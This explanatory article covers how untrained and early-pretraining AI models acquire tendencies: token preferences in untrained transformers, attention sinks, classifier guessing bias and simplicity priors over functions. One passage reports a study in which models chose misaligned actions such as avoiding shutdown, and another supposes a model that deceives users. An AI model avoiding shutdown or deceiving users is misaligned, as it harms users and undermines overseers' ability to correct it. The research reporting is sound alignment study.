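# Intrinsic dispositions of untrained and early-pretraining AI models

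## What would it mean for an untrained model to have dispositions?

The intrinsic dispositions of an AI model are tendencies that come from the model itself and not from what its developers set out to teach it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network does something useful. A tendency that exists before training, or appears very early in it, might belong to the network in a deeper sense than one that training adds later. Most people are interested in language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Whether a language model has tendencies of its own depends a good deal on what "tendency" and "own" mean.

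### From random weights to an assistant

Before training, a language model's weights are set to random numbers, a step called initialisation. The simplest method in the textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) draws every weight from a uniform or a normal distribution. According to the textbook, runs that use the same method can still end up performing quite differently. The draws are determined by a single number, the random seed, so anyone with the seed and the code can recreate the same starting network.

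Pretraining comes next and takes up most of the effort. The model works through an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of the process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens heavy on code, mathematics and question answering, and finally on 50 or 100 billion tokens for practice with long documents. The result is the base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not yet act as an assistant.

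Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The main Olmo 3 models first learned to imitate example conversations, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and then went through reinforcement learning, in which good answers earn a reward. For the larger model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. This order is a convention, and *Represented but misread* (2026) includes a model, Apertus 1.5, that went through reinforcement learning before it learned from paired answers.

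Researchers can study the start of training using checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save as training proceeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extends Pythia, a set of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and provides 154 checkpoints per run. The first holds the random weights at step 0. The next ten run from step 1 to step 512, with the step number doubling each time, and the rest come every thousand steps up to 143,000. Each step processes about two million tokens, and step 1,000 is still within the first one per cent of training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, from step 0 to step 36,000. These span about 76 billion of some 2.2 trillion tokens, or three and a half per cent.

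### Tokens, logits and loss

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often 50,000 or more. Given some text, it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_V}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $V$ is the vocabulary size. Equal logits give equal probabilities. During training, the loss at each position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when $p = 1$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

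If a model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, it gives every possible next token a one in 50,000 chance, so its loss is $-\ln(1/50{,}000) = \ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ on any text. Engineers use this number as a routine check. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher quoted in *bias initialization* (2023), advises checking that a new network starts at the loss implied by its number of possible outputs, since a different value points to a badly set final layer.

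Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, work out what happens when the logits are a little uneven. Let each be an independent random draw with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Over a large vocabulary the average of $e^{z}$ is then about $e^{s^2/2}$, so the sum under the fraction is about $V e^{s^2/2}$. The correct token's own logit averages zero, because random weights have no connection with the text. The expected loss is therefore

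$$\ln V + \frac{s^2}{2}$$

and an untrained network with scattered logits does slightly worse than a perfectly flat one. Under the modern scaling rules they consider, the penalty is tiny: 0.003 in their example of a network 4,096 units wide. If the developer sets the output layer to zero at the start, every logit is zero and the distribution is exactly flat. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) has a measurement from a real run with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. A flat distribution would have an entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) of 9.011, and at its first checkpoint the model stood at 98.3 per cent of that.

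A model with a loss near $\ln V$ can still slightly favour the same tokens on every input. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) report this bias in untrained transformers, the network design behind current language models, and find that the favoured tokens depend on the seed.

### What counts as a disposition

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from the simplest account of dispositions like fragility, on which an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M were C to occur. For a language model, the circumstances are inputs, and the model responds by assigning probabilities to outputs. A disposition is then a pattern of responses across possible inputs, most of which nobody will ever type, so one strange reply does not amount to a disposition.

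Researchers who test AI systems often use the word "propensity" for much the same thing. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define propensities as systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours and distinguish them from capabilities. More capability helps, or at least does no harm, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak for the task. They give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a one per cent chance of $500. The even chance of $30 has the highest expected value, but a very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the chance of $500.

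Researchers disagree about how much of a finished model's behaviour is stable in this way. In one test from *EigenBench* (2025), five well-known models each took on five prompted personas. The persona accounted for 79 per cent of the variance in the resulting scores for values, and the underlying model for 21 per cent. The model's share is some evidence of a modest disposition that persists across prompts. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) cautions that a model's description of itself may not match its behaviour, and *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) concludes that such profiles largely result from how they are measured.

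A test can make a model appear to have a disposition it lacks. Schaeffer and Koyejo scored models that give every token equal probability on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The scoring software picks the option label with the highest probability, and when all the labels tie, it picks the first. The model is therefore recorded as answering A every time and scores 22.95 per cent, the share of questions whose correct answer is A. When the software compares the full text of the answers instead, each token lowers an answer's log-probability by $\ln V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, so the answer with the fewest tokens is the most probable. An observer might record a bias toward A, or toward brevity, in a model that has neither. Philosophers call whatever creates this false appearance a mimicker. Their stock example is a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but would break whenever struck, because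 someone nearby hates the sound and would tear it apart.

A test can also miss a disposition that a model does have. Packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking, but the glass is still fragile. Similarly, a checkpoint that cannot yet write a sentence may have tendencies that no written test can reveal.

### What a model does and what it would become

So far the circumstances have been inputs to a model with fixed weights, but they can also include training. A behavioural disposition is how the current model would respond across a range of inputs, and a learning disposition is what it would tend to become if trained on certain data. A model can have a strong learning disposition while having nothing worth calling a behavioural disposition.

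Take a network whose output layer starts at zero. The earlier layers hold random weights and convert each input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, but the output layer multiplies that list by zero, so every token gets probability $1/V$ on every input. Now train the network for one step on a single example, in which token $y$ follows input $x$. Under plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, only the output layer moves on this first step, and on some new input $x'$ the logit of $y$ changes by

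$$\eta\left(1 - \frac{1}{V}\right) h(x)\cdot h(x')$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two lists. If the earlier layers give $x$ and $x'$ similar lists, training on one input also changes the output on the other. If the lists are at right angles, it has no effect on the other. These overlaps exist before training, but no prompt could reveal them in the untrained model's output. Two such networks with different random earlier layers would give identical outputs on every input before training, but they would learn differently.

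Researchers call what steers learning in this way inductive bias. It includes everything apart from the training data that makes a network learn one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. In a classic 1980 definition, quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell described it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the training examples. Mitchell also argued that every learner needs such a bias, an argument that *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) retraces. Suppose a learner has labels for ten objects and must label an eleventh. Some of the rules that fit the ten give one answer and some give the other, and the data provide no reason to prefer either. A truly neutral system could therefore only memorise, according to the forum essay *What is there in the neural network before learning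 happens?* In large networks, the bias comes less from limits on what they can represent than from softer tendencies to favour some of the many solutions they can represent, according to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026).

Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*. They used 16 objects that varied in colour, shape, size and pattern, and a hidden rule sorted the objects into true and false. Each network trained on a few labelled examples and then classified others. After one training step from random weights on images of five examples, a multilayer perceptron (a plain design with no built-in assumptions about images) scored 49.9 per cent and a convolutional network (a design built around local patches of an image) scored 49.8, no better than guessing. After 200 steps, the multilayer perceptron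 reached 63.5 per cent and the convolutional network 71.7. With fifteen examples, the gap shrank to under three points, so the design mattered most when there were fewer examples.

Starting weights can also carry a learning disposition. Bencomo and colleagues tuned the weights and step sizes in advance on thousands of similar tasks. After a single step on five examples, the two designs then reached 82.3 and 84.2 per cent, so most of the difference between them had gone. But those starting weights were no longer random, since earlier training had produced them. Something similar holds for language models. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks that start from scratch. Pretraining changes how a model will respond to further training, as well as what it does.

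This makes it risky to judge what a model tends to do by training it a little and watching. Philosophers discuss a dead wire attached to a device that makes the wire live the instant a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct if touched, even though it is dead until then. David Lewis's remedy was to require that the object keep the relevant internal property throughout the test. Prompting a model meets that condition because the weights stay the same. Training changes the weights, so its results are direct evidence about the model's learning dispositions but only indirect evidence about its behavioural ones.

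### Built in, drawn by chance or taught

"Intrinsic" is harder to define. A tendency may be called intrinsic because it comes from the architecture and training method, which all runs share, so it should appear whatever the random seed. It may also come from the seed itself, in which case it is specific to one run. People sometimes call a tendency intrinsic only because it appears early in training, although the model may have learned it from the first data it saw.

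In the main PolyPythias runs, the seed sets both the initial weights and the order and grouping of the training data, so a difference between two seeds could come from either. Later variants separate the two. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares small models that differ only in their starting weights with others that differ only in data order, and measures which kinds of text contribute most at each point in training. The pattern was highly consistent across starting weights, and data order seemed to cause somewhat more variation. The models had 160 million parameters and the measure was narrow, but the result is enough reason not to attribute every difference between seeds to the starting weights.

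Training data can give a model tendencies that matter. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI systems. They then tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. The rate was 9 per cent when about one per cent of the training text described AI systems behaving well, and 51 per cent when a similar amount described AI misbehaviour instead.

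Such evidence bears on the common assumption that an untrained model is a blank slate, with no tendencies of its own until training supplies them. Li and colleagues describe this as the prevailing view and try to overturn it. Tice and colleagues find a similar assumption in alignment research that focuses on post-training and so treats the pretrained model as a "relatively neutral substrate". Mitchell's argument rules out a neutral learner that generalises, so the blank slate is false as a claim about learning. Experiments can still test it as a claim about behaviour. They can also test whether any early tendency lasts, and whether it concerns something important, such as deception, rather than a preference for one arbitrary token.

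For alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, the origin of a tendency affects what developers can do about it. Suppose a developer finds that a model deceives its users. If the architecture or training method is responsible, a new random seed will not help, and other developers who use the same methods should expect the same problem. If the seed is responsible, another run might produce an honest model, but a clean safety test on one run is weak evidence about the next. If the training data is responsible, the developer can change it. The developer cannot tell which of these is true from a single finished model, and training a second one is expensive. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million.

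## What does a language model do before it has seen any data?

Li and colleagues measured the bias of untrained transformers towards certain tokens by feeding them random token sequences and counting how often each network ranked each token as the most likely to come next. The sequences are random, so if a network consistently favors one token, that bias must come from the network itself.

### A favourite token

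One test ran an untrained network on 2,000 random sequences, using a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If the top-ranked token were random for each sequence, the most common one would typically appear two or three times. The network's most common top-ranked token appeared 58.5 times as often as the most common token would by chance. If the chance count was two, the network ranked the same token first 117 times, or in nearly six per cent of sequences.

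Li and colleagues then varied the model design, the input length and the random seed. They used two sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 design, modified to encode position in a newer way, and a small version of LLaMA-2, a later design from Meta. The table gives the share of sequences in which the favourite token ranked first.

| Untrained network | Seed | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
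| Small GPT-2 | 42 | 2.60% | 4.85% | 5.20% |
| Small GPT-2 | 43 | 3.00% | 5.25% | 6.75% |
| GPT-2, 1.2 billion parameters | 42 | 3.95% | 6.20% | 6.35% |
| GPT-2, 1.2 billion parameters | 43 | 5.20% | 7.45% | 10.20% |
| Small LLaMA-2 | 42 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Small LLaMA-2 | 43 | 0.09% | 0.06% | 0.07% |

In GPT-2 the preference was stronger for longer inputs and in the larger network, where it reached 10.2 per cent. The larger network favoured token 23062 at every input length with seed 42, and token 20694 with seed 43. Both seeds used the same token vectors, so the difference came from the random weights in the layers between input and output. The small GPT-2 was less consistent, and with seed 42 the token it favoured changed each time the input length did.

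The LLaMA results only weakly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the preference is robust across designs. LLaMA's favourite token ranked first in only six to nine of 10,000 sequences. In 10,000 random draws from its 32,000 tokens, the most common token would usually appear four or five times. The favourite also changed with every input length. Nine appearances would be very unlikely by chance, so LLaMA may have a slight preference, but at an input length of 1,024 tokens it is less than a seventieth as strong as the small GPT-2's.

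The percentages are a safer guide than the published p-values, which give the probability of getting so strong a result by chance alone. The paper reports 10,000 sequences for every run in the table, but the GPT-2 p-values match a sample of 2,000.

A token can rank first and still be improbable. The small GPT-2 represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, initialized with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its logits have a standard deviation of about $0.02 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 0.55$. The largest of 50,000 such logits is typically about 2.4. Softmax then gives the top token about nine times the average probability, or roughly one chance in 5,500. Text sampled from this network would look like random tokens, and the preference becomes obvious only if one always picks the top-ranked token.

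### Why unrelated inputs come out alike

A transformer turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its vector and the final vector at the last position. If the final vectors for different inputs point in similar directions, the same tokens tend to score highest.

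In GPT-2, Li and colleagues found that the vectors for unrelated inputs became more similar from layer to layer. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They also averaged the final vectors over 2,000 inputs to find the shared direction. In 76 of 100 untrained networks, the token that best matched this direction was the network's favourite token.

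The shared direction begins in the MLP, which applies a simple function, the activation, between two random matrices. One common activation is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose two unrelated inputs reach a ReLU unit as $u$ and $v$, independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. Before the activation, their product averages zero. Afterwards neither can be negative, and each averages $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the product averages $1/(2\pi)$. The square of each output averages $1/2$, because ReLU removes half of the distribution. Over many units, the expected cosine similarity is

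$$\frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32$$

The tanh function is symmetric around zero, so its outputs average zero and unrelated inputs stay at right angles.

The second random matrix roughly preserves angles, so the next block starts with inputs that are already similar. If their similarity is $\rho$, one more ReLU block raises it to

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + (\pi - \arccos\rho)\,\rho\right)$$

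Starting from zero, this gives 0.32 after one block, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the value approaches 1 in a very deep network. Li and colleagues measured 0.31 and 0.49 in simulations of the first two blocks.

Real transformers contract more slowly because their residual connections add each block's input to its output, which preserves some of the differences between inputs. GPT-2 also uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is almost a straight line near zero, so its asymmetry has little effect on very small numbers. However, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before the MLP. This raises the standard deviation of GELU's inputs from about 0.011 to 0.55, enough for the asymmetry to matter.

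### How attention strengthens the effect

An attention step gives each position a weighted average of vectors from that position and all earlier ones. The network computes a score for each pair of positions, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Before training, the network's parameters are random and the scores are all close to zero, so the $i$-th position takes a nearly equal average of the first $i$ vectors. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that this also holds with rotary position encoding, a common method that rotates the vectors used to compute the scores by an angle that depends on position. Random vectors have no preferred direction, so rotating them makes no difference on average.

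Averaging strengthens whatever the vectors have in common. Take two unrelated sequences of $T$ tokens after one ReLU block, and scale every vector to length 1. Any two different vectors, from the same sequence or from different ones, have an expected overlap of $\rho = 1/\pi$. Now replace each sequence by the average of its $T$ vectors. The overlap between the two averages is still $\rho$, because it is the mean of $T^2$ overlaps that each have expected value $\rho$. The averages are shorter than the original vectors, though, because their differences partly cancel. The squared length of each average is

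$$\frac{T + T(T-1)\rho}{T^2} = \frac{1 + (T-1)\rho}{T}$$

where the first $T$ in the numerator comes from pairing each vector with itself. Dividing the overlap by the squared length gives the cosine similarity:

$$\frac{T\rho}{1+(T-1)\rho} = \frac{T}{T+\pi-1}$$

For $T = 128$ this is $128/130.14 \approx 0.98$, the value Li and colleagues measured. A second MLP in place of the attention step would have reached only 0.49. The formula also fits the stronger preference for longer inputs, because longer inputs involve more averaging.

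Attention has no such effect if the inputs start with nothing in common. Li and colleagues removed parts of a 12-layer network and fed it random vectors. The average similarity between inputs was 0.46 in the full network, 0.25 with only the MLPs and about 0.0001 with only attention. The attention-only network was not biased toward any token.

### Why LLaMA is different

The LLaMA result is probably weak because the model's MLP uses a gated unit called SwiGLU, which multiplies each activation by a second random combination of the same input. For two unrelated inputs, these second factors are independent and average zero. The products therefore also average zero, and the shared direction does not form.

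Two other analyses support this explanation. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates how a SwiGLU block changes the similarity between token vectors at initialisation. By its formula, the similarity stays the same when the vectors are unrelated and falls by at most about 0.01 when they are already similar. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a learning disposition: how much training a small network on one input changes its output on another. With plain ReLU, even unrelated inputs affect each other by a constant amount. Gating multiplies this effect by the similarity of the inputs, so unrelated inputs no longer affect each other.

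LLaMA also differs from GPT-2 in its normalisation and output layer, so an experiment that changed only the gate would be more conclusive. If the gate is responsible, extreme token preference is mostly a feature of an older design. Lyu and colleagues note that current open language models widely use gated units, especially SwiGLU.

### The first position stands out

In both designs, averaging also reduces the variance at later positions. If the vectors going into an attention step are uncorrelated and have variance $\sigma^2$, an average of $i$ of them has variance $\sigma^2/i$. The first position averages only itself, so it keeps the full variance. By position 32, the standard deviation has fallen to $1/\sqrt{32}$, or about 18 per cent, of its value at the first position. Li and colleagues measured this in an untrained attention block and found almost exactly the predicted decline.

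They propose that this difference leads to attention sinks. In many trained language models, later positions give a large share of their attention to the first token, even when that token has nothing to do with the text. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a common explanation is that attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. This explains why a sink exists but not why it is usually at the first token, which the variance could explain.

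To test the idea, Li and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models with a correction that gave every position the same variance. They counted an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in each layer) as a sink if it gave the first token more than a quarter of its attention on average. One version of the correction multiplied the attention output at position $i$ by $\sqrt{i/T}$, where $T$ is the maximum length. The model with this correction had almost no sinks and predicted text about as well as the ordinary one. A second version multiplied by $\sqrt{i}$ instead. This equalises the variance just as well but only reduced the number of sinks, so the overall scale of the outputs must matter too.

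Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, created a new sink in a trained model, Llama-2-7B, by stopping the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it. The token then kept its full variance, as the first token does. Exaggerating how far its attention output differed from the average also made it a sink, but enlarging the output did not. They traced the cause to a few neurons with unusually large weights in an early MLP. One of these responds strongly to the first token and writes a very large value into a few dimensions of its vector, which draws the next layer's attention to that token. An untrained network also has the difference in variance between the first token and later ones, but its attention is still nearly uniform, so it has no sink.

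Other evidence suggests that the starting variance only partly explains attention sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that any model with ordinary softmax attention must form a sink to solve certain tasks that depend on a trigger, however it is trained. It also cites a finding that changes to normalisation can suppress the huge values while the sinks remain, which does not fit easily with the chain of causes that Li, Jiang and colleagues describe. The proof is still compatible with the variance account, because a task can make a sink necessary while the variance determines where it forms.

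Position also affects how much each token can influence the output. If attention simply averages each position's vector with those before it, each token in a three-token sequence contributes a third of the last position's vector after one step. After two steps, the shares are 61, 28 and 11 per cent, because the first token is part of every average that the second step combines. More layers increase the imbalance. Residual connections carry the last token's vector straight to the output, so the last token also has a strong influence, and tokens in the middle have the least.

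Chowdhury found this U-shaped pattern in untrained versions of GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen2. In a 24-layer Qwen2 with random weights and 2,048 input tokens, the predicted and measured influence had a rank correlation of 0.99. The pretrained Qwen2 kept the U shape but added sharp peaks, including some at the boundaries between documents. Trained language models tend to use information from the middle of a long input poorly, and Chowdhury argues that the architecture makes this likely from the start. However, Chowdhury measured influence, and greater influence does not guarantee that a model will retrieve information accurately.

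### Untrained classifiers have favourites too

The same kind of bias appears in networks that sort inputs into a few classes. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024) ran pictures of cats and dogs through small untrained image networks. Networks with tanh activations usually labelled about half the pictures as dogs. Networks with ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each group of units, usually put nearly all the pictures in one class. That class varied with the random weights, so across many networks, cats and dogs were chosen about equally often.

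Whether a network has this bias depends on a comparison between two variances. For fixed weights, let $O_c$ be the network's output for class $c$, which varies from picture to picture, and let $\mu_c$ be its average over all the pictures. The average itself varies from one random initialisation to another. Francazi and colleagues measure the bias by

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{variance of } \mu_c \text{ across initialisations}}{\text{variance of } O_c \text{ across inputs}}$$

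When $\gamma$ is close to zero, the two classes have almost the same average output, and which one has the higher output depends on the individual picture. When $\gamma$ is large, the averages are so far apart that the same class has the higher output on nearly every picture.

In a wide network with a random output layer, this ratio is $\gamma = \rho/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the similarity between the hidden vectors of unrelated inputs. The part that all the hidden vectors share produces the numerator, and the part that differs produces the denominator. $\gamma$ is about 0.47 with one ReLU layer, 0.97 with two and 1.5 with three. When $\gamma$ is 1, every split of the pictures between the two classes is equally likely, and above 1 a lopsided split is more likely than an even one.

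The token that GPT-2 favours overall is its top prediction far less often than the class that a classifier favours overall, because GPT-2 has some 50,000 other tokens to choose from. Most inputs raise the score of at least one of those tokens enough to put it ahead.

Francazi and colleagues prove that, for a network with one wide hidden layer, the bias appears exactly when the hidden units' average output over the dataset is not zero. Shifting ReLU downwards can therefore remove the bias. Data that is not centred on zero, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, can create the bias even without ReLU. Extra layers can only amplify a bias that is already there.

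The bias also affects early training. A network that puts every picture in one class scores 50 per cent on a balanced set of cats and dogs, so training has to reduce the bias before accuracy can rise. In the experiments, this took longer when $\gamma$ was larger.

### Where normalisation goes

Developers can remove or keep the bias by changing where they put the normalisation. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues, 2026) compares two common methods in ReLU networks. Batch normalisation subtracts each unit's average over a group of inputs, and layer normalisation subtracts the average over all the units for a single input. Both also rescale the result. When either comes after ReLU, it removes the positive average that ReLU creates, and the untrained network splits its guesses evenly. When either comes before ReLU, ReLU creates a new positive average. The bias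 then stays moderate at any depth if the network uses batch normalisation, but keeps growing with depth if it uses layer normalisation.

GPT-2 normalises before each MLP's activation, not after it. Its final layer normalisation does little to remove the shared direction. Directly after ReLU, that direction is "all units positive", so subtracting the average over units cancels it. In GPT-2, a random matrix between the activation and the final normalisation turns it into an arbitrary direction, and the subtraction leaves most of it in place.

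The order of normalisation and activation can also affect training. When Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues moved batch normalisation after the activation in a small image network, the network learned faster and its early predictions were more balanced.

Transformer developers also choose whether to normalise before or after the residual addition, and normalising afterwards can make a related problem worse. Attention makes the tokens within a sequence more alike, as well as strengthening what different sequences share. Wang and colleagues show that tokens become alike faster in deep networks that normalise after each addition, because every attention step then has the same relative weight. If the network normalises only the input to each step, the running total grows from layer to layer and later steps change it less. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the uniform average from the attention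 weights at initialisation, the similarity stopped growing. Some of their 48-layer networks that normalised after the addition collapsed during training. All the tokens in a sequence ended up with nearly the same vector, and the networks' predictions were little better than ignoring context and using each token's overall frequency.

### A preference without a meaning

An untrained GPT-2 would rank the same token first on many possible inputs, so its bias toward that token counts as a disposition on the simple account. The bias comes from the architecture, and the seed determines which token ranks first. Li and colleagues report that traces of such seed-specific biases survive training.

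However, the preference has nothing to do with what the token means. The number 23062 is only the token's place in a list, and the untrained network contains no information about the text it stands for. Developers draw every token's starting vector from the same distribution, so swapping the vectors for "yes" and "no" would produce an equally likely network with any preference between the two words reversed. If an untrained network happened to give "kill" the highest probability, that would not be evidence of hostility.

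## Which functions do untrained networks favour?

A network with fixed weights gives one output for every possible input, so it computes one function. Many different weights give the same function. If one doubles every weight in a yes-or-no ReLU network that has no constant terms, for example, all its answers stay the same. Researchers call the rule that takes each setting of the weights to its function the parameter-function map. Random weights therefore amount to a random function, and the prior over functions is the list of probabilities that results:

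$$P(f) = \text{the probability that a network with random weights computes } f$$

The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) traces the idea to early work on Bayesian neural networks and infinitely wide networks, which long predates the current debate about simplicity.

If an untrained network were equally likely to compute any function, it would be Mitchell's neutral learner, which can only memorise. Real priors over functions are extremely uneven, even for a single neuron.

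### One neuron by hand

Consider a neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs "yes" if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > 0$ and "no" otherwise. It has no bias term (a constant added to the sum). Both weights come from the same distribution, which is symmetric around zero, so all four sign combinations are equally likely. Suppose $w_1$ happens to be larger in size than $w_2$.

| Signs of $w_1$, $w_2$ | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | Number of yeses |
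|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −, − | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| −, + | no | no | yes | no | 1 |
| +, − | no | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| +, + | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

If $w_2$ is the larger weight, the two middle rows trade places and the counts are still 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each count therefore has probability 1/4.

Two binary inputs allow 16 different functions. If all 16 were equally likely, the constant "no" would have probability 1/16, but for the neuron it has probability 1/4. This is partly because the neuron can compute only six of the 16 functions. (It can't compute "exactly one input is 1", for example.) Those six aren't equally likely either. The constant "no" and "at least one input is 1" have probability 1/4 each, and the other four have 1/8 each.

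Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved the general result. With $n$ binary inputs and no bias term, the number of yeses $T$ satisfies

$$P(T = t) = 2^{-n} \quad \text{for } t = 0, 1, \dots, 2^n - 1$$

As in the table, the proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. Each of the $2^n$ sign patterns gives a different count.

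With seven inputs there are 128 possible questions and $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. If every function were equally likely to be drawn, more than 99 per cent of draws would answer "yes" to between 47 and 81 of the questions. The neuron does so only 27 per cent of the time. It answers "no" to every question once in 128 draws, whereas an even draw would practically never produce that function. For the neuron, a very low number of "yes" answers is as likely as a middling one, but far fewer functions have a very low number, so each of them is far more likely to be drawn.

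Mingard and colleagues also proved that, in infinitely wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens this preference for lopsided functions. Francazi and colleagues found a similar preference in their untrained classifiers, which put nearly all the pictures in one class.

### The simplicity bound

Lopsidedness is a crude measure of simplicity, since a function that alternates between "no" and "yes" is perfectly balanced but very simple. A more general measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints all the function's answers. A short loop can print 128 alternating answers, but a program that prints the results of 128 coin flips usually needs about 128 bits. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers usually estimate it with Lempel-Ziv compression, which finds repeated patterns in the list of answers.

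Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied a bound to neural networks that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input-output maps of many kinds:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $K(f)$ is the approximate complexity of the function, $a$ determines how quickly the ceiling falls as complexity rises, and $b$ determines how high the ceiling starts. Both constants depend on the network, not the function. If $a = 1$, each extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling, so ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand.

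The reason is that a common function is easy to describe. First describe the network's design, then list all its functions from most to least probable and give the position of the one you want. At most $1/P$ functions can have a probability of $P$ or more, so the position takes about $\log_2(1/P)$ bits. This gives, roughly,

$$K(f) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{P(f)} + \text{(bits needed to describe the network)}$$

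which rearranges to the bound with $a = 1$.

The argument shows that probable functions are simple, but a simple function can still be improbable. For example, the single neuron never computes the very simple function "exactly one input is 1". The bound also doesn't prove that a network has any bias, because a network that made every function equally likely would satisfy it too. Mingard and colleagues point this out and add that the rigorous version covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large. The approximate version works well on small systems for reasons that nobody fully understands. Their result for the single neuron, however, proves the bias directly.

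### Sampling billions of networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the idea on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. They drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. When they ranked the functions from most to least common, the probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank $r$:

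$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}$$

By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1 per cent. If the formula holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but with ten billion draws we can test it over only the first ten or so orders of magnitude.

All the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and it made little difference whether the weights came from a normal or a uniform distribution. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on part of a function and tested it on the rest, it made more errors on more complex functions. They argued that most real problems have a good deal of structure, so a preference for simple functions would explain why large networks generalise instead of just memorising their training data.

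### Turning the bias down

Researchers could rarely change the bias very much, so this argument left open the possibility that some other property of the networks explained their success. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) set out to fix this weakness. With tanh activations, researchers can change the bias by changing the scale of the random weights. At large scales, a deep tanh network becomes chaotic, meaning a small change in the input can completely change the output.

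Mingard and colleagues used tanh networks with ten layers, again on seven binary inputs, and raised the weight scale from 1 to 8. At scale 1, the probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$, so the two effects cancel:

$$\underbrace{2^{K}}_{\text{number of functions}} \times \underbrace{2^{-K}}_{\text{probability of each}} = 1$$

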